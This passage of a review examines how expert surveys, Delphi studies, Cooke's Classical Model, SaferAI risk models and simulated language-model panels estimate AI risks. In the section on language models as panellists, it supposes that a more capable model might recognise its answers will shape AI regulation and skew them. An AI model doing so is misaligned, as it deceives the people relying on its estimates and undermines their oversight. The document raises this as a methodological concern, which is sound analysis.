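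In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about more specific dangers. They invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harmful bias. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information got the most agreement, between 70% and 91% depending on the risk. Agreement was between 70% and 86% for risk assessments before release, and between 62% and 87% for outside audits before release.

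The two surveys are not independent evidence for the same measures, because Uuk and colleagues took their list from published proposals and cite Schuett and colleagues as a source for more than half of it.

Uuk and colleagues also revised a longer list of 37 measures after 15 people at an AI safety conference had rated it. Two of the five lowest-rated measures, restrictions on deepfakes and labels for AI-generated content, don't appear on the final list, so the 13 specialists in democratic processes could not choose them. They combined two others, ethics reviews and a rule that at least two people must approve critical decisions, with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors in a single item called "risk-focused governance structures". Between 59% and 79% of respondents agreed that this package would reduce the risks, and it became one of the paper's eight priority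 measures. A regulator can't tell from these figures whether the experts wanted ethics reviews or only chief risk officers.

The description of a measure can also affect its rating. The paper's table of measures describes both "transparent governance structures" and "sharing safety cases" as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions. A safety case is actually a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If respondents saw the table's wording, their ratings are weak evidence of what they think of safety cases.

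Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible. They inferred this from a "not feasible" option that respondents could tick instead of giving a rating. They counted everyone who didn't tick it as believing the measure was feasible, including people who had no opinion. The 24 experts who wrote comments on feasibility were more doubtful. Some wrote that nobody can yet predict a model's specific risks before training it. Others thought techniques for making a model unlearn harmful knowledge were too immature to rely on.

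The instructions also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This let experts judge the measures themselves rather than the politics around them. But several respondents objected that a measure's effect would depend heavily on these assumptions, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the practical effects as a result. They also caution that experts who agreed a measure would reduce a risk might still oppose it, because the survey did not ask them to consider costs. Even so, the paper recommends that governments make audits and incident reporting mandatory, which the ratings alone can't justify.

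### How the type of answer changes the advice

The 15 people at the conference rated how effective each measure would be, and no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. In the main survey, majorities agreed that many of the measures would effectively reduce risks. The two groups were different, but they may not have disagreed, since an expert can think a measure helps without thinking it helps a lot.

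Uuk and colleagues also asked the 76 experts to choose the ten measures that would work best together. Almost two-thirds included outside audits, and the other leading measures, such as incident reporting, remained popular. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher than it had in the individual ratings, while giving outside researchers access to models and restricting fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) ranked lower. One explanation is that some measures overlap, so that giving other researchers access to a model adds less if auditors already examine it. Uuk and colleagues caution that the differences might instead come from inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

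An invented example shows how much the type of answer requested can change the result even when nobody's views change. Suppose a funder with $10 million asks ten experts about four projects. Six think outside testing is best, followed by a whistleblower hotline and then training, and they expect no benefit from research on how to verify AI treaties. The other four think treaty research is far better than the rest, followed by the hotline, training and testing, all of which they expect to help a little.

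| What the funder asks | Outside testing | Hotline | Training | Treaty research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would this project reduce the risk?" (experts who agree) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| "Which project is best?" (votes) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "Which two projects are best?" (votes) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| "How would you divide the $10 million?" (average) | $2.4 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $3.2 million |

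The first question produces a three-way tie and puts treaty research last. Testing wins if each expert has one vote, and the hotline wins if each has two, although nobody thinks the hotline is the best project. Treaty research wins when the experts divide the money, because its four supporters would give it $8 million each. Budgets show how much better people think one option is than another, while agreement and votes do not. But budgets also give more influence to people with extreme views, whether or not they are right.

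In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in work on existential risk answered two types of question. They first rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Preventing people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, with 43 respondents wanting more work on it. Preventing a takeover by AI systems that don't share human goals averaged −0.14. Respondents then chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular, while only 15% chose technical research on AI safety, which came tenth of 14.

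These leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, so their answers don't necessarily mean that they worry little about AI systems taking over. Because the questions were about additional resources, the answers also depend on how much each person thought the community was already spending. Someone who considers an AI takeover the greatest danger could still answer "less" if they think other problems have been neglected.

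The scale also let respondents vote for more of everything. Anyone who assumed a fixed total would have had to give some problems a negative score, so two people with the same priorities could have given different answers. Another respondent wanted a separate category for a pause in AI development, and would have given it "much more". We can't tell from the averages how many others would have done the same.

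Support for a slowdown also depends on the options offered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Many researchers may have changed their minds during three years of rapid progress, but the questions also differ, since someone can be optimistic about fast progress and still favour slowing down as a precaution. "Slowing or stopping" also covers two policies. A company could slow down by testing its models for longer, whereas stopping would probably need an international agreement. A government would need to know how many respondents supported each policy, and whether they wanted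 their own country to act alone.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts rate a list over several rounds and get feedback between them. Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran one with three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies.

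The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each level came with descriptions of ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
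| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, on average, of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030.

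Saeri and colleagues also calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, along with their places when experts picked their top three concerns:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Place among top concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Joint 4th |
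| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 1st |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 2nd |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |

The five risks have almost the same mean severity score, but some have a much higher chance of catastrophe than others. The mean treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the second adds far more harm. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first would cost at most $100 million and the second at least $50 billion on average, 500 times as much. A funder who wants to prevent the largest losses should look at the chance of catastrophe.

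MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, lets visitors sort the risks by any of these measures. The page describes the chance of catastrophe as the percentage of experts who "chose" that level. But experts divided their points among all the levels, so 21.5% is an average probability, not a share of the panel.

### Where a catastrophe begins

Saeri and colleagues changed their definition of a catastrophe before the study began, after asking six experts to complete a draft of the survey while thinking aloud. The draft counted financial losses above $10 billion as catastrophic. Because some AI risks already exceed that amount every year, the team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses between the two figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but judged that a sixth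 level would make the survey harder without improving the answers enough.

Ordinary losses can add up to meet even the higher threshold, which many readers wouldn't expect. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which is evidently $100 billion spread over the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers each earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Someone who pictured a single disaster might have given the same risks a low probability, and the average combines both interpretations.

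The descriptions also equate very different harms. Level 5 starts at either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues note that "authoritarian lock-in", also at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They warn that small changes in the descriptions could move individual risks above or below 10%, which they call a reference point for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold.

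Yet they also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing dam safety guidelines as examples. A dam failure is a sudden disaster, so a tolerance level designed for one is a poor guide to accumulated losses from fraud.

A reader also cannot combine the 18 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were instead independent, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

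### Severity and concern

Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. This may be one reason why overreliance on AI ranked much higher as a concern than by severity. The number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a difference between two risks' severity scores may come from who rated them. Specialists may know more about a risk, but they may also be especially worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The team could test whether the difference comes from the raters by comparing two risks using only the ratings of experts who rated both.

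Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts care about things the scale doesn't fully capture, and some of the written comments support this. One panellist chose overreliance because it develops silently and would be very hard to reverse, and deliberately left out risks that governments and companies would probably deal with soon. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covers a gradual loss of judgment. Another panellist chose loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected". Others chose the risks that seemed most likely to cause great harm, or risks already doing damage.

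The question about concern therefore let each expert decide what mattered most, while the severity scale gave everyone the same definition. A funder looking for neglected problems would find more clues in the reasons for people's top concerns, while one comparing the size of dangers would need the severity ratings. Experts' top concerns varied widely. Only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks, about twice the 12.5% that would result if everyone picked three risks at random.

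Sometimes the scale had no suitable answer. One of the 24 risks was that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, but all ten kinds of harm concerned people, property or the environment. The instructions told experts to adapt the description of human rights, which many found difficult. The risk got low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude that experts consider it unimportant.

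### Mitigations that nobody specified

With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or countries fell by a larger proportion, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%.

The survey described pragmatic mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. Saeri and colleagues kept the wording vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor responses without meaning much even to specialists. Their pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future, as the team intended.

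But the comments show that experts imagined quite different policies. For dangerous capabilities, one assumed that governments would regulate computing power and require companies to test models before releasing them. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third panellist objected to the words "cost-effective" and argued that AI, like nuclear power, needed safety measures whatever they cost. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore averages estimates based on many different policies, and no government could adopt all of them or know which one made the difference.

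The team could have made the description more specific without using an arbitrary number by listing the measures that governments and companies would take, such as outside audits and incident reporting, and asking every expert to assume the same list. Experts might have disagreed about whether governments would ever adopt the measures, but they would have been estimating the effects of the same policy.

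The way people use numbers may also have affected the size of the reductions. One panellist noticed that estimates for overreliance differed by about five percentage points between the two scenarios, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of moving estimates by round numbers like 5 or 10. Saeri and colleagues add that the largest falls were mostly for risks that started high. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or companies may already be working on them, but high estimates also have more room to fall. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

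### Three rounds and a definition of consensus

Before revising their answers in the second and third rounds, experts saw charts of the group's ratings, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a figure for how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback changed the result.

The supplement includes comments from experts who changed their minds and from others who didn't. After reading the other comments, one expert raised the vulnerability of schools and universities to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Another moved developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for protecting human autonomy. A third still held that everyone in the AI industry was at least highly vulnerable to false information, while acknowledging that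 this might not be the consensus. The team chose these excerpts for their clear and distinct reasoning, so they don't show how common each reaction was.

To save time, the survey in later rounds was pre-filled with each expert's previous answers. If the answers barely moved, that would not prove that the experts had considered the feedback and rejected it, because some may have clicked through without changing anything. To tell the two apart, the team could have asked experts to confirm each rating, or left the boxes blank for a random half of the panel.

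Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on vulnerability and responsibility ratings before judging whether the group agreed. At least 90% of ratings had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. According to the main text, more than 60% also had to match the median exactly, but the supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%. Suppose 100 experts rate a company's responsibility, with 55 answering 4, 20 answering 3, 20 answering 5 and five answering 2. The median is 4, and 95 ratings are within a point of it. The panel has reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

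The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is most exposed and differ about who is moderately exposed. The scale may explain some of this pattern, because its highest answer is 5, "extremely vulnerable". Two people with different views of a very serious vulnerability both have to answer 5, while the same difference in the middle of the scale would produce a 3 and a 4.

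The team did not apply a consensus rule to severity, because each expert gave a probability distribution instead of a single rating. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Three rounds of feedback did not settle these disagreements. Saeri and colleagues suggest that structured debates between people who disagree might do better.

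### From ratings to advice

The panel's ratings of responsibility come closest to a recommendation. For most risks, experts assigned the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues asked for one rating that combined an actor's duty to address the risk, its ability to do so and its role in causing harm. One panellist rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, explaining that a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Another panellist might agree with the first about what governments should do and still rate governance bodies "primarily responsible". Asking about duty, ability and cause separately would have shown which disagreements were about policy and which were about the meaning of "responsible".

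Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts which measures would work, what they would cost or how hard each risk would be to reduce. They state this limit and describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, not of the value of acting. A funder therefore can't use the ranking alone to divide $10 million.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, goes further. According to its list of main findings, experts "point to" a need for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The panel didn't rate any of these policies; the team inferred them from the size of the risks and from the gap between those who are vulnerable and those who are responsible. The policies may well be sensible, and some panellists argued for stricter regulation in their comments.

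Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study of how effective measures are and how easily they could reduce each risk. Such a study could use a short list like the one Uuk and colleagues drew up, with each measure described separately and given a cost. It could also ask experts by how many percentage points each measure would lower a risk, since "agree" can mean either a tiny effect or a huge one. The experts would then be making forecasts, and the organisers would need a way to find out whose forecasts deserve the most weight.

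## Structured expert judgment and scored experts

In Cooke's Classical Model, analysts weight experts by how well they answer test questions, so the result depends on how the analysts score the answers.

### How the scores work

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the usual procedure, in which an expert answers each question with three numbers instead of one best guess. Suppose the question is how many serious flaws outside testers will report in AI models next year, and an expert answers 3, 12 and 40. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 3 (the 5% quantile), an even chance that it is below 12 (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below 40 (the 95% quantile).

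The three numbers divide all possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the shares that actually occur on *M* test questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The analysts measure the gap between them as

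D = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

D is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score turns the gap into a probability:

Calibration = P(χ²₃ > 2 × *M* × D)

Here χ²₃ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is commonly used to test whether counts fit a prediction. The score is roughly the probability that an expert with accurate quantiles would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

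Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analysts also score how much each answer narrows things down. For each question they set an overall range, from the lowest 5% quantile that any expert gave to the highest 95% quantile. They stretch it to include the true answer if necessary, and add 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of this overall range that the expert's four ranges cover, then

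Information = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

The analysts average this score over the questions. When the overall range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1.

An expert's combined score is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off, α. Each expert's weight is their combined score divided by the sum of all the experts' combined scores. To choose α, analysts can try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the pooled answer the best combined score on the test questions.

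The pooled answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their three numbers instead is easier but hides disagreement. If one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and another answers 40, 50 and 60, the averages are 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. That range is as narrow as either expert's own, and both experts considered its median unlikely. Averaging the two distributions gives a 90% range from about 6 to about 59.

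### Two experts and ten test questions

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten test questions. The counts and information scores below are invented, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% quantile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 3 |
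| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Combined score | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight with no cut-off | More than 99% | Less than 1% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

For expert A, D is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89, which a chi-squared quantity exceeds 83% of the time. This is the best possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a question to fall in the lowest range. For expert B, the same steps give 15.0, which a chi-squared quantity exceeds 0.2% of the time.

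B's 90% ranges missed the true answer six times out of ten. An expert whose ranges deserved 90% confidence would miss six or more in only about one of 6,800 such exams. B's answers were twice as informative as A's, but B would need an information score about 460 times A's to earn the same weight. Among 322 experts in real studies, Hanea and Nane found information scores from 0.25 to 3.81, so the highest was about 15 times the lowest. Calibration therefore determines most of the weight. Even with a weight of zero, B still has some influence, because B's quantiles help set the overall range.

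Of the same 322 experts, 73% scored poorly on calibration, with scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. A decision maker who relies on one expert's range will therefore usually misjudge how uncertain the answer is.

However, the scores are sensitive to small changes. If one of A's true answers had fallen in the lowest range instead of the third, A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges, but one of them gets four medians exactly right. Because an answer that equals the median counts as falling below it, this expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise analysts not to read much into differences between scores above 0.05, but the weights depend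 on those differences. If the two experts were equally informative, the one with the exact medians would get less than half the other's weight.

### Whether the weights improve predictions

Analysts choose the weights that work best on the test questions, so checking the weights on the same questions makes them look more accurate than they are. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. On the questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted answers beat a plain average of the experts' distributions in all but one study.

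A fairer check uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, scored the pooled answer on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001. The combined score with performance weights was on average 3.4 times as high as with equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but 1.4 times as high on the held-out questions.

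The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, because calibration scores within a single panel often differ by a factor of thousands. A government that worries mainly about overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

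Critics have found the gain from performance weights smaller or less reliable. Colson and Cooke describe an analysis by Robert Clemen, who removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40.

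Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then marks the forecast down for giving too low a chance to the tail that was removed.

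The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cooke invented the method he is defending, and his check is weak for any single study. With ten test questions, holding out 20% leaves only two to check against. Results also varied widely. The performance-weighted score was more than seven times the equal-weight score in one study and less than half of it in another.

The best predictor of where performance weights would do well was how well the best expert was calibrated. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the average advantage on held-out questions was 1.54 times, compared with 1.14 times otherwise. The number of experts and the number of test questions did not predict where the weights would do well. Weighting therefore helps most when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert, and a panel on AI risk may not have one.

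Performance weights also matter less when a decision maker wants only a best estimate. Hanea and Nane write that equal weights often estimate the middle of a distribution well, and that performance weights better describe the uncertainty around it. Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis is more favourable to performance weights. Across 75 million held-out predictions from 62 studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median 74% of the time.

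Researchers also disagree about how many test questions are enough. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, suggests that one or two questions can indicate whether performance weights will beat equal ones. Colson and Cooke urge caution because weights based on so few questions vary widely. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for an exercise with up to 35 real questions.

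### The IDEA protocol

Cooke originally had a facilitator interview each expert alone. IDEA adds a group discussion, and it asks each question in four parts:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Cooke's format fixes the confidence level and asks experts for a range that matches it, while IDEA lets them choose a range and then say how confident they are in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert who gives a low estimate of 5%, a high of 30%, a best guess of 15% and a confidence of 70% is giving a 30% chance that the true value lies outside the range, so analysts can fit a wider distribution to the answers.

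For AI risk, results so far measure agreement between experts rather than accuracy. In an early 2025 study that used IDEA, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed at one step of an attack with help from an AI model, for models at five levels of ability. The study gave them a baseline of 25% for attackers without AI. According to *Scalable Delphi*, two panels of these experts agreed that the chance would rise with the model's ability, but their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

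In a second cybersecurity study, the experts' estimates moved closer together after they saw one another's views, with disagreement falling from 0.73 to 0.55 on the measure of spread that *Scalable Delphi* uses. As with Delphi, this shows that the experts influenced one another, but it doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate.

### Risk models made of expert estimates

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, built IDEA into a larger procedure, which it published in December 2025 as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The team first chooses a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. It then breaks the expected yearly harm into parts:

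Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, the three steps have chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, and each success causes $1 million in harm. On average, 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $10 million a year.

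The team first fills in these numbers for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, relying on past incidents where it can. It then links each number to a benchmark. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate what the number would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. This gives a curve relating test scores to risk, so the team can estimate the risk from a new model without reconvening the experts.

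To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats the process many times. Drawing all the values from one expert keeps together estimates that rest on the same assumptions. SaferAI gives its experts practice in calibration, but each has the same chance of being picked regardless of their scores, so it leaves out the best-supported feature of Cooke's method.

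Multiplying many estimates also multiplies their errors. If an expert overestimates each of seven steps by a fifth, the final figure is about 3.6 times too high. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in arguments that an AI system is safe. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven independent parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, and they doubt anyone could reach this for judgments about future events.

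SaferAI acknowledges several other weaknesses. Its estimates describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate the risk of rare, enormous losses. It prefers scenarios with historical precedents, which leaves out attacks that only AI makes possible. It also treats some of its estimates as independent, although more attackers would presumably try if their chance of success rose.

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, record similar worries from their workshop. A model with five numbers has ten pairs of numbers that might depend on each other, and one with ten numbers has 45. Most current risk models assume that the numbers are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Participants also warned that adding detail without good data gives a false sense of accuracy. Any set of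 scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the totals may be lower bounds on the risk.

### Language models as panellists

A single SaferAI risk model can take its experts up to a month of part-time work. To save time, the team tried a simulated panel in which a language model played five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The simulated estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed sensibly when the team changed the attacker or the defences. They closely matched those of one of two human groups. When the team used two benchmarks to measure similar abilities, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated panel was consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

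Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz ran broader tests for *Scalable Delphi*. Each panel consisted of five personas played by one language model, and the main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since surpassed. In the tests with known answers, each panel saw AI agents' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark and predicted the score of an agent the researchers had left out. The predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply using the other agents' mean score. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels lost most or all of their ability to tell strong agents from weak ones, because they had been relying on what they knew about particular AI systems.

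For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts.

| Question | Panels compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack step succeeds | Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 points |
| Same | GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 points |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 points |
| Size of payments to attackers, after rewording | GPT-5.1 and human experts | Within 6% |
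| Sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050, with high warming | Both models and human experts | About 65 mm against 120 mm |

In the first three rows, each model panel appears closer to human experts than the experts were to each other, but this depends on which humans serve as the reference. Panel B's estimates were lower than panel A's, and Claude's were higher. If those differences held on every question, Claude's estimates were nearly 30 points above panel B's.

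The row on payments shows how much the wording of a question matters to language models too. The question was how much victims pay when they do pay, but most of the simulated experts estimated the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasons, then reworded the question and ran it again, which would be expensive with human experts. They also added newer observations to the sea-level study, which lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

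The simulated panellists are much less independent than they look. In the first round, answers from different personas played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while answers from the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5, and the gap between models barely changed. Five personas are therefore close to one expert answering five times, so averaging them removes little error. Their stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on, and contained the true answer 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Using several language models would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

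Participants in the workshop on risk modelling saw the appeal of simulated experts, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. But Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is circular. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate AI and skew them accordingly. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than a simulated one, even if the simulated panel is at least as accurate. And because human panels disagree so much, the fact that a simulated panel matches one of them is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

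### Questions that suit the method

Structured judgment suits questions such as how much a safeguard would lower the chance that an attack succeeds. In the invented example above, a safeguard that cuts the second step's chance from 20% to 10% halves the expected harm, from $10 million to $5 million. It would still halve the harm if the experts had overestimated the number of attackers tenfold. The estimate of a safeguard's relative effect can therefore be more reliable than the estimate of total harm, as long as attackers don't respond by trying more often or changing methods. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give different estimates of yearly damage but rank safeguards in the same order.

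The method does not suit questions about what to do. If analysts asked experts for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the amount a funder should spend on outside testing, they could not score the answers, because no later observation could show that the right amount lay outside an expert's range. The method also cannot add an option that is missing from the questionnaire. Doing well on test questions justifies giving an expert more influence over the estimates, but not over how to weigh the outcomes.

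Good test questions are hard to write, even for questions about safeguards. Hanea and Nane prefer to test experts with predictions that are on the same subject as the real questions and can be checked soon after the experts respond. They treat past facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. The AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, so questions about them can't serve as a test. Questions about next month's benchmark scores resolve quickly, but someone who predicts those scores well may know little about what criminals will do with the models.

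Analysts also can't assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the connections between quantities, and vice versa. Hanea and Nane therefore recommend test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. That is difficult when the real question asks for the probability of a single event, because analysts can observe whether the event happens but not its true probability. A panel that combines biologists and AI researchers needs questions from both fields, or separate tests. If the panel includes language models, the answers must not be in their training data.

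The most promising test questions come from experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use the same model with or without a safeguard, then count how many in each group succeed. Experts would give quantiles for both counts before the results came out, and their scores would show who understands the effect of safeguards. SaferAI hopes to register predictions about such experiments in advance. But following Hanea and Nane's advice would require about 15 results, and SaferAI notes that these studies are expensive and that new AI models quickly make them obsolete.

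## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Organisers of a forecasting tournament can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, so they don't need separate test questions. This works for forecasts about next year's benchmark results but not for forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, by paying participants to predict one another's forecasts and to persuade one another.

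### Four months of argument

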